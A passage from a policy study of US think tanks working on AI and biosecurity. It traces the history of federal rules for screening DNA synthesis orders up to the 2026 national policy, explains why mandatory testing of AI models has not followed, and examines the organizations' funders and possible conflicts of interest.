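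The Pentagon's 2023 Biodefense Posture Review created a new council on biodefense two years after Parthemore and Weber called for a stronger focus on biological threats. CSR may have helped bring this about, but COVID-19 had recently disabled an aircraft carrier, so the Pentagon already had reason to act. Better evidence of CSR's influence would be an account from one of the review's writers, or a feature of the council that only CSR had proposed.

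### Two commissions

The Commission on Biodefense and the NSCEB have similar names, and both hold meetings and send recommendations to Congress, but they have very different powers. Private donors fund the Commission on Biodefense, and its members are former officials. It can't summon a witness or introduce a bill, and no agency has to answer it. When a CSET researcher spoke to this private panel about risky research, CSET still called her remarks testimony (Schuerger, in *Caroline Schuerger's Testimony Before the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*).

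Congress set up the NSCEB as an independent commission within the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Its legislator members could and did introduce its proposals themselves. The advantage was clear when its vice chair, Michelle Rozo, testified about its report to a House Armed Services subcommittee on April 8, 2025, because her audience included people who had helped to write it. In *Testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo* (2025), she thanked the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, as "my fellow Commissioner." Another commissioner, Stephanie Bice, had introduced her, and the NSCEB's chair, Senator Young, had just spoken.

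A University of Virginia researcher wrote in *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025) that the NSCEB had turned a slogan about biotechnology into "a legislative checklist." The Commission on Biodefense has had its own checklist since 2015 but has to find members of Congress willing to act on it.

### What would count as influence

An organization has influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, but a distinctive detail that appears first in an organization's proposal and later in a law is fairly strong evidence of influence, especially if nobody else had suggested it. So is a statement crediting the organization from an official who made the decision and has nothing to gain by sharing the credit.

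The Commission's strongest evidence of influence on Congress predates its interest in AI. Its 2015 report called for a single national biodefense strategy, and 14 months later, in December 2016, Congress required the Pentagon and three other departments to write one. Others had already complained about scattered responsibilities, so the Commission probably made an existing idea easier to adopt.

House Science Committee Chairman Brian Babin and McCormick wrote to agencies asking whether they had carried out the NSCEB's recommendations, according to the committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. The letters show that Congress had come to use the NSCEB's report as a standard for judging agencies. The replies would be better evidence of influence if any agency named something it did because of the report.

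Attendance at events is much weaker evidence. Aides go to learn, to meet people or because a member asked them to, and organizations tend to invite those who already agree with them. Citations are a little better, since they identify a document that someone used. But a staff member may look for a citation after the decision, and experts cite one another. Pannu helped to advise the NSCEB in 2024 and cited its report to Congress in 2025, so that citation is not fully independent support.

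Some influence would leave no trace. If the government decided against restricting a kind of biological data, the reason might have been CSET's comment or a shortage of agency staff.

How much these channels can achieve also depends on officials' interest. According to CGSR, high-level White House interest in biosecurity has repeatedly risen and collapsed over nearly 30 years and six administrations. When interest is low, a good proposal can go unread for years. Once a new scare comes, even a mediocre proposal may become policy within months if it is ready.

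## Did their advice on screening DNA orders become policy?

A federal advisory board recommended the main parts of DNA-order screening in 2006, long before most officials took an interest in it. Most of the Washington groups that study AIxBio have since asked for screening in some form. In November 2026 the White House made it a firm requirement for scientists who receive federal life-sciences funding, but no one else has to buy from a company that screens.

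So many people wanted DNA orders screened that a match between one group's report and the final policy is weak evidence of influence. But a group has some claim to credit if it was the first to propose a particular feature that later appeared in the policy.

### What screening checks

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends a text file of its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Before making the DNA, the company screens the order with software that compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a sequence of concern, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the planned use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes DNA to order.

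A match often has an innocent explanation, because vaccine researchers need pathogen DNA and harmless microbes share many sequences with dangerous ones. Federal guidance in 2010 advised companies to follow up only when an order resembled a regulated agent more closely than anything else on record. Some commenters wanted companies to flag every order that was similar enough to a regulated agent, even if it resembled something else more closely. Officials declined because this would have taken far more expert labor and nobody had a good rule for deciding how much similarity was worrying.

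Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe DNA synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material. A company can screen an order without knowing whether its designer used AI, although Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software that had not been updated. Screening also doesn't cover every route, since scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it made from scratch.

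### Two decades of voluntary rules

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about these orders to 2002, when scientists in New York announced that they had built poliovirus using its published sequence and commercially available DNA. One of the scientists called it a warning. Blue Heron Biotech was among the first companies to check orders, and after the 2001 anthrax letters it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens.

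In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church circulated a proposal to screen all DNA orders, license synthesis machines and set up a clearinghouse to investigate suspicious matches. Two years later a *Guardian* reporter bought a 78-letter fragment of the roughly 185,000-letter smallpox genome, using an invented company name and the address of a London house. Scientists had helped him choose a fragment that posed as little hazard as possible, but the story embarrassed the industry.

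Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to head off bad legislation. In 2004 Congress had made it a serious crime to synthesize the smallpox virus, and had defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the vaccine strain too. DNA companies feared committing a felony by filling an ordinary order, and wanted clear rules in place before anything went wrong.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, recommended mandatory common standards for screening, customer checks and record keeping. It also wanted the government to tie federal funding to the use of compliant suppliers. An interagency group that took up the report chose voluntary guidelines instead, because officials could update them easily and would not need a new regulatory system. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older article in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same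 argument in more general terms, that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly.

CSIS's involvement began in October 2007, when at least one of its researchers joined colleagues from MIT and the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, to write *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*. The report's options included approved screening software for DNA companies and measures for owners of benchtop synthesizers, but it recommended none of them.

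Companies then worked out many of the practical details themselves. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automated check of orders against a preselected, continually updated list, which was faster and cheaper than having experts review matches. Critics thought it less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen both sequences and customers and to keep records for eight years. The health department issued its voluntary guidance in 2010.

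According to a Venter Institute report, voluntary compliance with the federal screening guidance was pervasive by 2015. The institute still thought a condition on federal funding would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because federally funded scientists made up a large share of their customers. The White House began reviewing the guidance in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, but let the review lapse until 2020. California acted before Washington in one respect, passing a gene synthesis law in 2022 that applies to its public universities.

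### Two presidents and a late deadline

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI introduced the funding condition, 17 years after the advisory board recommended it. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a two-stage framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to begin checking sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, on April 26, 2025. From October 13, 2026, they were to check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, and watch for small orders that could be combined.

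President Trump had already revoked Biden's order when the first stage came due. Nine days later, on May 5, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and aimed to extend screening to research without federal money. The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, suppliers had trouble knowing which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues say the new order canceled the old requirements, but on October 2, 2026, the lawyer Ram (2026) warned companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the second stage would begin in 11 days without the guidance officials had promised.

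Congress began working on a broader rule during the delay. On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the executive branch would review its scattered biosecurity powers and start to fill the gaps. The screening requirement would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank.

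The open letter asking Congress to require screening and record keeping came out on June 3. On August 31, members of both parties introduced H.R. 10197, a House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law when the White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order.

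### What the policy requires

Scientists and institutions with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers." The health department will publish a list of them. Each supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The rules phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

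| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Buyers with federal research money | Buyers with federal research money |
| Shortest sequence of concern | 200 nucleotides | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 |
| Who vouches for the screening | The company | Mainly the company, by attesting to it | NIST, which tests screeners and suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Not covered | Rules on their sale | New machines refuse any job without a verified screener's approval |
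| Main consequence of ignoring it | None | Suppliers lose federally funded customers | Buyers can lose funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years |

The White House has tied compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Universities therefore have good reason to control what all their laboratories buy. Benchtop DNA synthesizers will be able to work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified.

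In a *Science* article, Stanford biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. 王 (2026) summarized the article for Chinese readers in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Other experts praised the policy but found gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that the 50-nucleotide threshold would let people avoid screening by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace the many machines already in use, but they don't have to.

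The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Officials are supposed to carry out the policy in a way that "encourages" screening of all orders, but they cannot enforce this. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A rule on private companies would generally need an act of Congress, which may be why the White House did less than Trump's order had aimed for.

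Foreign suppliers that want American grantees as customers will have to meet the same standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide screen orders in a way outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it.

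NIST has to write the standards, maintain the method for identifying sequences of concern and test everyone's screening, but these duties are "subject to the availability of funding." Endy doubts that the funding is guaranteed, and the president had proposed a large cut to the agency's 2026 budget.

Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization, offer a way to judge the results in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want would-be attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of certified suppliers makes that last goal harder to reach because it also shows which suppliers aren't certified, but honest buyers need the list to comply.

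### Who asked for each part

The table compares the parts of the policy with early proposals and later requests from the Washington groups. Most of the early dates come from the history by Epstein and colleagues, who all work at RAND.

| Element | Early proposal | Request or option from the Washington groups | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing orders with known dangerous agents | Church, 2004 | CNAS, 2024 | Yes, as advice in 2010, then through funding rules |
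| Making federal grantees use suppliers that screen | Federal advisory board, 2006 | Commission on Biodefense, 2022, for buyers generally | Yes, in 2024 and 2026 |
| Customer checks | Federal advisory board, 2006 | FAS, 2026 | Yes |
| Eight years of records | Industry consortium, 2009 | None traced | Yes |
| Checking pieces of about 50 nucleotides | Public comments, 2020 | None traced | Yes |
| Controls on benchtop synthesizers | Church, 2004 | CSIS with others, 2007, as an option; Commission, 2026 | Yes, for new machines |
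| Tests of how well screening works | Church, 2004 | Rath for FAS, 2023 | Yes, by NIST |
| AI that predicts what a sequence does | None traced | CSIS, 2025 | Not yet; NIST will write the method |
| Signed certificates from design tools | None traced | Rath for FAS, 2023 | No |
| A legal duty to screen that covers private buyers | Federal advisory board, 2006, in its call for mandatory standards | Commission on Biodefense, 2022 | No; two bills pending |

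The ideas that became policy were in circulation before the six organizations took them up, and the Commission on Biodefense, CSR and CSET did not yet exist when Church and the advisory board wrote. The policy leaves out the ideas most clearly belonging to one of the six, such as Rath's certificates and the CSIS system of AI-based prediction. The most distinctive detail that survived is the eight-year rule. The consortium's companies used that period in 2009, and the 2010 guidance justified it by the eight-year statute of limitations for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

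This is evidence against a think tank having designed the policy, but it doesn't rule out a smaller part. Groups that keep repeating a proposal can make it familiar, so that officials turn to it when they need to act. The sequence of events most suggestive of influence involves the Commission on Biodefense. It asked Congress in 2022 to require verified vendors, and in July 2023 Anna Eshoo, then a Democratic representative from California, and Senator Ed Markey sponsored the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. Eshoo joined the Commission two years later. She may have got the idea from the Commission, or from any of the scientists and companies who had been promoting it since 2006. The Commission may also have recruited her because she already agreed with it.

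### Other explanations

DNA companies have a better claim to credit than the think tanks, since they tested screening and wrote much of the first common protocol. They also have a commercial reason to want a mandate. Gronvall told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening is fairly fixed, because each near-match takes up an expensive employee's time. This puts companies that screen carefully at the disadvantage CSIS described. Gammack wants a federal law partly because separate state rules, such as those in a bill pending in California, would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

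Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could protect large companies from competition, because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. They suggest public NIST standards and a bigger market of outside screening services to help small suppliers. Industry support probably made the policy easier to adopt, but companies had wanted clear rules since 2006, so their support does not explain why the government acted when it did.

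Fear of AI explains the timing better. The first binding federal step was part of an order on AI, and the Trump administration kept screening as a policy in its own AI Action Plan. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the June 2026 letter, but Trump had ordered a new policy 13 months earlier. The letter may have sped up the policy document, which was already late. It mainly called for a law, which has not been passed.

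Groups outside the six also worked on the letter. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology-policy think tank on the right, says in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that it helped organize the letter. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which promotes faster scientific and technological progress, published Sentinel Bio's screening strategy the same month. IFP's earlier report, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, urged the government not to rely on the industry's goodwill. Together with AEI, these groups could present screening to a Republican administration as protection for American biotechnology, which probably helped the idea outlive Biden's order. Their most visible work came in 2026, too late to have caused Trump's order of May 2025.

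In July 2025, before the policy was final, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI advocacy group, advised the White House to cover whole institutions instead of individual grants. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) also asked Congress to write the requirement into law, so that a new president could not drop it. The rule that one researcher's violation can count against a university partly meets the first request. The second has not been met, and the White House can revise its policy at any time.

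Health-security organizations outside the six made compliance cheaper. NTI and the World Economic Forum called in 2020 for a common international screening system, and a new body in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now offers free software for it. An MIT project, SecureDNA, began developing its own free system in 2019. It compares orders with dangerous sequences in encrypted form, so that neither the customer's design nor the list of dangerous sequences leaks. The Johns Hopkins center runs a website that guides suppliers and laboratories through the federal rules. Officials could require screening in part because small suppliers no longer had to build the software themselves.

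The Johns Hopkins center's view has shifted. In 2010 Gronvall praised the voluntary guidance and said officials should resist calls for stricter oversight. She later argued that federally funded researchers should have to use compliant suppliers, so that screening would give those suppliers a business advantage. She changed her position as prices fell, and the change makes her argument more persuasive than if she had always wanted a mandate.

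Incidents drew attention to screening but rarely led directly to rules. Voluntary guidance came four years after the *Guardian* story, and a review that followed the horsepox experiment stalled. More recently, federal agents found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals, and Cotton publicly warned of a biological threat from China. This may help explain why a Republican senator led the 2026 bill.

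Mehta and Hopkins combine several of these causes using political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics come together. They count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. The count includes letters and reports as well as binding orders, so it measures attention better than progress. Mehta and Hopkins both work at the Johns Hopkins center, whose director signed the June letter. Still, the theory fits the record well. The solution existed by 2010, COVID-19 and AI made the problem urgent, and support in both parties sustained the idea through a change of president. The six organizations could have helped draw attention to the problem without supplying the solution or creating the favorable politics.

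### Why the government has not required AI testing

CNAS, CSIS and the Commission on Biodefense also want the government to test AI models for biological risk. The federal government tests some models with the companies' cooperation, but no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing. The November policy is aimed at DNA suppliers and their customers and does not change this. S. 3952, a Senate bill cited by the Congressional Research Service, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, but Congress has not passed it.

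Neither recommendation has become law, and DNA screening rests on presidential policy. The White House could use research grants to get DNA orders screened, because biologists depend on federal money and DNA companies depend on biologists. The largest AI companies don't depend on research grants. The government could attach conditions to the AI services it buys, but a developer could turn down those contracts and keep selling to everyone else.

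Screening DNA orders is also a more definite task than testing AI models. Experts still argue about which sequences are dangerous, but a company can compare an order with a list, investigate any match and refuse the sale. There is no equally accepted rule for when a chatbot's help becomes dangerous. Without one, officials could still learn something useful from a mandatory test, but the results alone would not settle whether to stop a release.

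Company opposition is only part of the explanation. Gammack and other DNA suppliers have asked for binding rules on their own industry. The AI executives who signed the June letter supported rules on a different industry, which put little burden on them. But Anthropic proposed the same month that governments should require tests of models like its own, so AI companies are not united against a mandate. The Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI and its fear of falling behind China are probably bigger obstacles.

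Time may also matter. Advocates of DNA screening waited 17 years for the first binding federal step, while most proposals for testing AI models for biological risk are only about three years old. A wait that long would do more harm in AI, because a test written for the chatbots of 2023 is already of little use for the models of 2026, whereas companies still screen DNA orders for much the same pathogens as in 2010.

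## Who pays for these organizations, and does it affect what they say?

The organizations that want DNA orders screened and AI models tested depend mostly on gifts and grants, and one donor, Open Philanthropy, has given to at least five of the six. Open Philanthropy mainly advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, after making most of the grants described below. In a 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, staff at Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to pursue new biological weapons. The organizations' largest shared donor therefore already has an opinion on the question they are trying to answer, which is how much easier AI makes it.

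### One donor in five sets of records

CSET would probably not exist without Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the donor recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch the center. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, bring the total to about $102 million. In its own announcement, CSET gives the 2021 increase as $42 million, but puts total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million and calls Open Philanthropy its "main funder". The next-largest grant with a public date is $3 million for work on AI and cybersecurity in March 2022, recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

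Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for CSET's founding grant in unusual detail. Its staff worried about AI accidents and arms races, and thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority. They trusted Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, partly because he shared their concern about new technologies. Another member of the founding team, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. But the staff also feared that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation, and they wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in early 2021, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.92 million grant that August.

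The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) has received six grants, worth about $12.4 million in total, from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program. The first, for $410,000, dates from March 2020. The largest provides $6.53 million over three years for fellowships, policy work and general operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks — Biosecurity Fellowships, Policy, and General Operations*. It averages about $2.2 million a year, roughly a third of CSR's 2024 revenue.

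A search of tax records could miss this money. Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, a summary of tax filings, lists only $2.4 million in grants to CSR between 2020 and 2025, with the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation as the largest funder at $825,000. Open Philanthropy recommends grants that other bodies pay, which may explain the gap. Some of CSR's other donors fund different subjects: the MacArthur Foundation has supported its work on nuclear weapons and climate, and a December 2025 grant from the Carnegie Corporation is for work on nuclear weapons in space. CSR's biological work therefore appears to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy.

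The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is the only one of the six organizations with no Open Philanthropy grant in the records traced. Its AI work has another donor with firm opinions, the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI. The institute gave $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk, according to FAS's announcement, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The institute's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025) gives the same sum. In the announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, wrote that the power of AI systems was growing "unchecked." The grant paid for the June 2025 biology roundtable, among other meetings.

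### The Commission's vaccine makers

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense lists two current donors, Open Philanthropy and Bavarian Nordic, a Danish company that makes a vaccine against smallpox and mpox. Its 18 past donors include SIGA, which makes a smallpox drug, Emergent, which makes an anthrax vaccine, and Elusys and PharmAthene, which worked on anthrax products. The list also includes a maker of diagnostic tests, the biotechnology industry's trade association, two universities and NTI. The donor page gives no amounts or years. It still names the Hudson Institute as fiscal sponsor, so it probably predates the Commission's move to the Atlantic Council in September 2025.

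Open Philanthropy began supporting the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2015, and its gifts came to more than $13 million by the time of a $5.2 million grant in July 2022, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support (2024)* records a further $4.6 million over two years, which brings the total to at least $17.6 million.

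It is harder to establish who has paid since the move. In its announcement, the Atlantic Council (2025) named Open Philanthropy but not the "other donors," so it is unclear whether Bavarian Nordic is among them. Open Philanthropy dates the $4.6 million to 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, but a two-year grant from either year would have run past the move.

### What CNAS and CSIS disclose

The two general institutes draw on many more donors, including weapons makers, technology companies and governments, and publish the size of gifts in ranges. The most recent list found for CNAS covers October 2022 to September 2023, the year before its report on AI and biology. Four donors gave $500,000 or more: Open Philanthropy, the defense company Northrop Grumman, an Air Force office, and Schwab Charitable, a fund that lets individuals give without being named on the list. Google's charitable arm,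 the Japanese embassy and CSET, which is itself funded largely by Open Philanthropy, each gave between $250,000 and $499,999.

Further down, the CNAS list includes Lockheed Martin, Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Microsoft, Taiwan's representative office and the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Emergent and Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures Foundation is CNAS's largest grantmaker, having given $3.5 million over several years, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. CNAS's revenue was about $14 million in 2024, so Open Philanthropy is an important donor there but far less dominant than at CSET.

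CSIS used to keep its donors' names private. When a reporter asked about them in 2014, a senior vice president replied, "As a matter of policy we don't provide such information," according to *Heavy Hitters, Deep Pockets*. Tax forms would not have named the donors either, because a charity's public filing shows how much it received but not who gave it. CSIS's *Our Donors* now lists gifts of $5,000 or more for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The list covers the period when Adamson and Allen published their report on AI and bioterrorism, but not most of the working group's meetings, which came later.

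Amazon, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX each gave CSIS at least $250,000, according to its *Corporations* list. Google, Microsoft, Merck and the drug industry's trade association each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Meta, Nvidia, Emergent and Gilead each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* puts the governments of the United States, Japan and South Korea in its top range, along with Taiwan, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the next. Open Philanthropy gave less than $50,000. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists a gift of between $100,000 and $249,999 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term survival of humanity and gets much of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

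| Organization | Main funders found | Amounts and years | AI and countermeasure companies | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy; Hewlett Foundation | $55m (2019), $8m and $38.9m (2021); Hewlett $3m (2022), $275,000 (2024) | Google.org, $1m or more; Microsoft, Scale AI, Apple and Nvidia, less than $200,000 each | Donor list has no years |
| CSR | Open Philanthropy; V. Kann Rasmussen and MacArthur foundations | About $12.4m (since 2020); $825,000 (2021–2023); $600,000 (2020–2025) | None traced | CSR's own donor list not traced |
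| FAS | Future of Life Institute | $1.5m over 18 months (announced 2024) | None traced | General donor list not traced |
| Commission on Biodefense | Open Philanthropy | $2.97m (2020), $1.35m (2021), $5.2m (2022), $4.6m (2024 or 2025) | Bavarian Nordic; earlier Emergent, SIGA, Elusys, PharmAthene | Company amounts and years; most donors since the 2025 move |
| CNAS | Open Philanthropy; Northrop Grumman; US Air Force | $500,000 or more each (2022–2023) | Google.org, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft; Emergent | Exact amounts; later lists not traced |
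| CSIS | Defense and technology companies; US and Asian governments | $250,000 or more each (2024–2025) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia; Emergent, Gilead, Merck | Exact amounts; share spent on biology |

A skeptical reader of these records might suspect three kinds of influence. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may steer attention toward that risk, vaccine makers may profit when an organization they fund calls for more vaccines, and AI companies may give money in return for favorable treatment. If money changed the advice, organizations with different donors should give different advice, in ways that suit those donors.

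### Donors who fear AI

By that test, the suspicion about Open Philanthropy is poorly supported. CSET has received by far the most money from it, yet Batalis argued that chatbots mostly repeated available information, and safeguards on AI models fill half of one row in her table. CSR's leaders, who also depend on Open Philanthropy, write about AI mainly as a help to defenders. The Commission took Open Philanthropy's money for almost a decade before making a separate recommendation on AI. The most confident warning about chatbots, which also put the danger soonest, came from CSIS, where Open Philanthropy's gift was tiny. CSIS also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which complicates its case, but that gift was also small for an institute of its size.

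The date of a report predicts its level of alarm better than its donor does. In January 2024, the congressionally funded National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology judged that language models did not significantly increase the risk, and later that year CNAS called AI's effect marginal. Reports written after the models improved express more concern. The commission's agreement with CNAS is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the commission's staff had borrowed part of their analysis from Batalis.

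CSET's caution is also weak evidence that it resists its main donor, Open Philanthropy. In 2019, Open Philanthropy said that it feared premature regulation of AI and hoped CSET would be careful not to cause it. CSET sets out options and declines to campaign, which is close to what the donor wanted.

Donors' influence is easier to see in which subjects receive attention. The Future of Life Institute's grant to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) paid for a series of meetings and reports on AI and nuclear weapons, military systems, hacking and biology. Some of this would have happened anyway, since FAS commissioned its memos on AI and biology in 2023, a year before the grant. But the 18 months of paid work on AI used staff time that could have gone to other subjects, and as far as the records show, nobody offered a similar sum for a series on laboratory accidents.

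The institute paid for the biology project, and its employee Hamza Chaudhry wrote one of the briefing papers. FAS left the licensing proposal he reported out of its policy options, and none of the options calls for a pause like the one in the institute's 2023 letter. The project still put Chaudhry's paper in front of officials and congressional staff.

### Companies that sell countermeasures

The companies that fund the Commission have a more direct interest. The US government is the main buyer of products such as anthrax vaccine, which few people would buy for themselves, so if the Commission persuades the government to spend more on biodefense, some of that money can go to its donors.

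However, organizations without such donors have asked for the same kind of spending. CSR wanted a roughly fivefold increase for the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense program, and it has no vaccine makers among its known funders. CSET's donor list has none either, and Batalis still included vaccines, drugs and diagnostics among her safeguards. CSIS accepted money from Emergent, Gilead and Merck, but the three recommendations in its report on AI and bioterrorism do not mention countermeasures. After COVID-19, advisers had reason to want the country to prepare more vaccines even without a company's encouragement.

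The suspicion is more plausible when it concerns particular products. Several of the Commission's priorities, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air, would not benefit the vaccine makers on its list, and a vaccine candidate for every family of viruses might bring them new competitors. But the Commission has also published a separate report on smallpox, and both Bavarian Nordic and SIGA sell products against the disease. The government might be right to buy those products, but readers of the report should know about the connection. Comparing the six organizations' broad recommendations cannot show whether it made a difference.

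CNAS and CSIS present a milder form of the same difficulty. CNAS recommended a more flexible biodefense, which would not obviously help a company like Emergent that sells a vaccine against one disease. The CSIS working group asked Congress to renew the law behind the national medical stockpile, which would help such a company. But the group had many other reasons to ask, and Emergent's gift of less than $100,000 is small compared with the largest gifts.

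### AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear on any of these organizations' donor lists, but other companies with a large stake in AI do. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google.org and the Musk Foundation in the $1 million to $9,999,999 range, and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own group, in the $200,000 to $499,999 range. Amazon and Google, which support CNAS and CSIS, are major investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

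Some of the philanthropists also have a financial interest. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic in 2021. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, is on CSET's list, and he served on the congressional biotechnology commission. These investments do not show that anyone wanted a favorable report. People who feared AI had a reason to support a company that promised to develop it carefully, but they may now gain if its products sell.

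CSIS comes closest to what one would expect if donors influenced a think tank's proposals. It takes money from five large AI and chip companies, promised a strategy that would put little burden on industry, and proposed no minimum standard for chatbot safeguards. But its main example of a design tool was Evo 2, which its donor Nvidia had helped to release, and it wanted a federal center to test the most powerful such tools. CNAS, which has money from Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, called for regular tests of general models and raised the possibility of licensing dangerous design tools. Licensing would have little effect on most of these donors because many design tools come from universities, but tests of general models would affect them directly.

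The Commission treats OpenAI generously, although no AI company is known to have paid it. The Commission's July 2026 update cites three OpenAI pages, two of them to support its praise of AI built for biology. It also recommends giving federal agencies access to advanced commercial models, which could lead to sales for OpenAI. No AI company appears on the Commission's donor page, but that page is probably out of date, and the Atlantic Council did not name its other donors.

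A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had information the Commission needed. AI companies know more than outsiders about what their models can do, and an OpenAI employee had spoken at the Commission's meeting the month before. The Commission could have been just as generous without receiving any money. CSIS also relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for its evidence about chatbots, but it used their statements as warnings. Independent testing would reduce this dependence more than a ban on corporate gifts would.

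The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has no known funding from AI companies, gave an industry award to the head of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2026. The same evening, it honored Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode campaigns for AI rules, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who have pressed for federal limits on AI companies (FAS, 2026). Those other honors make the industry award look less like favoritism.

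### How the organizations answer

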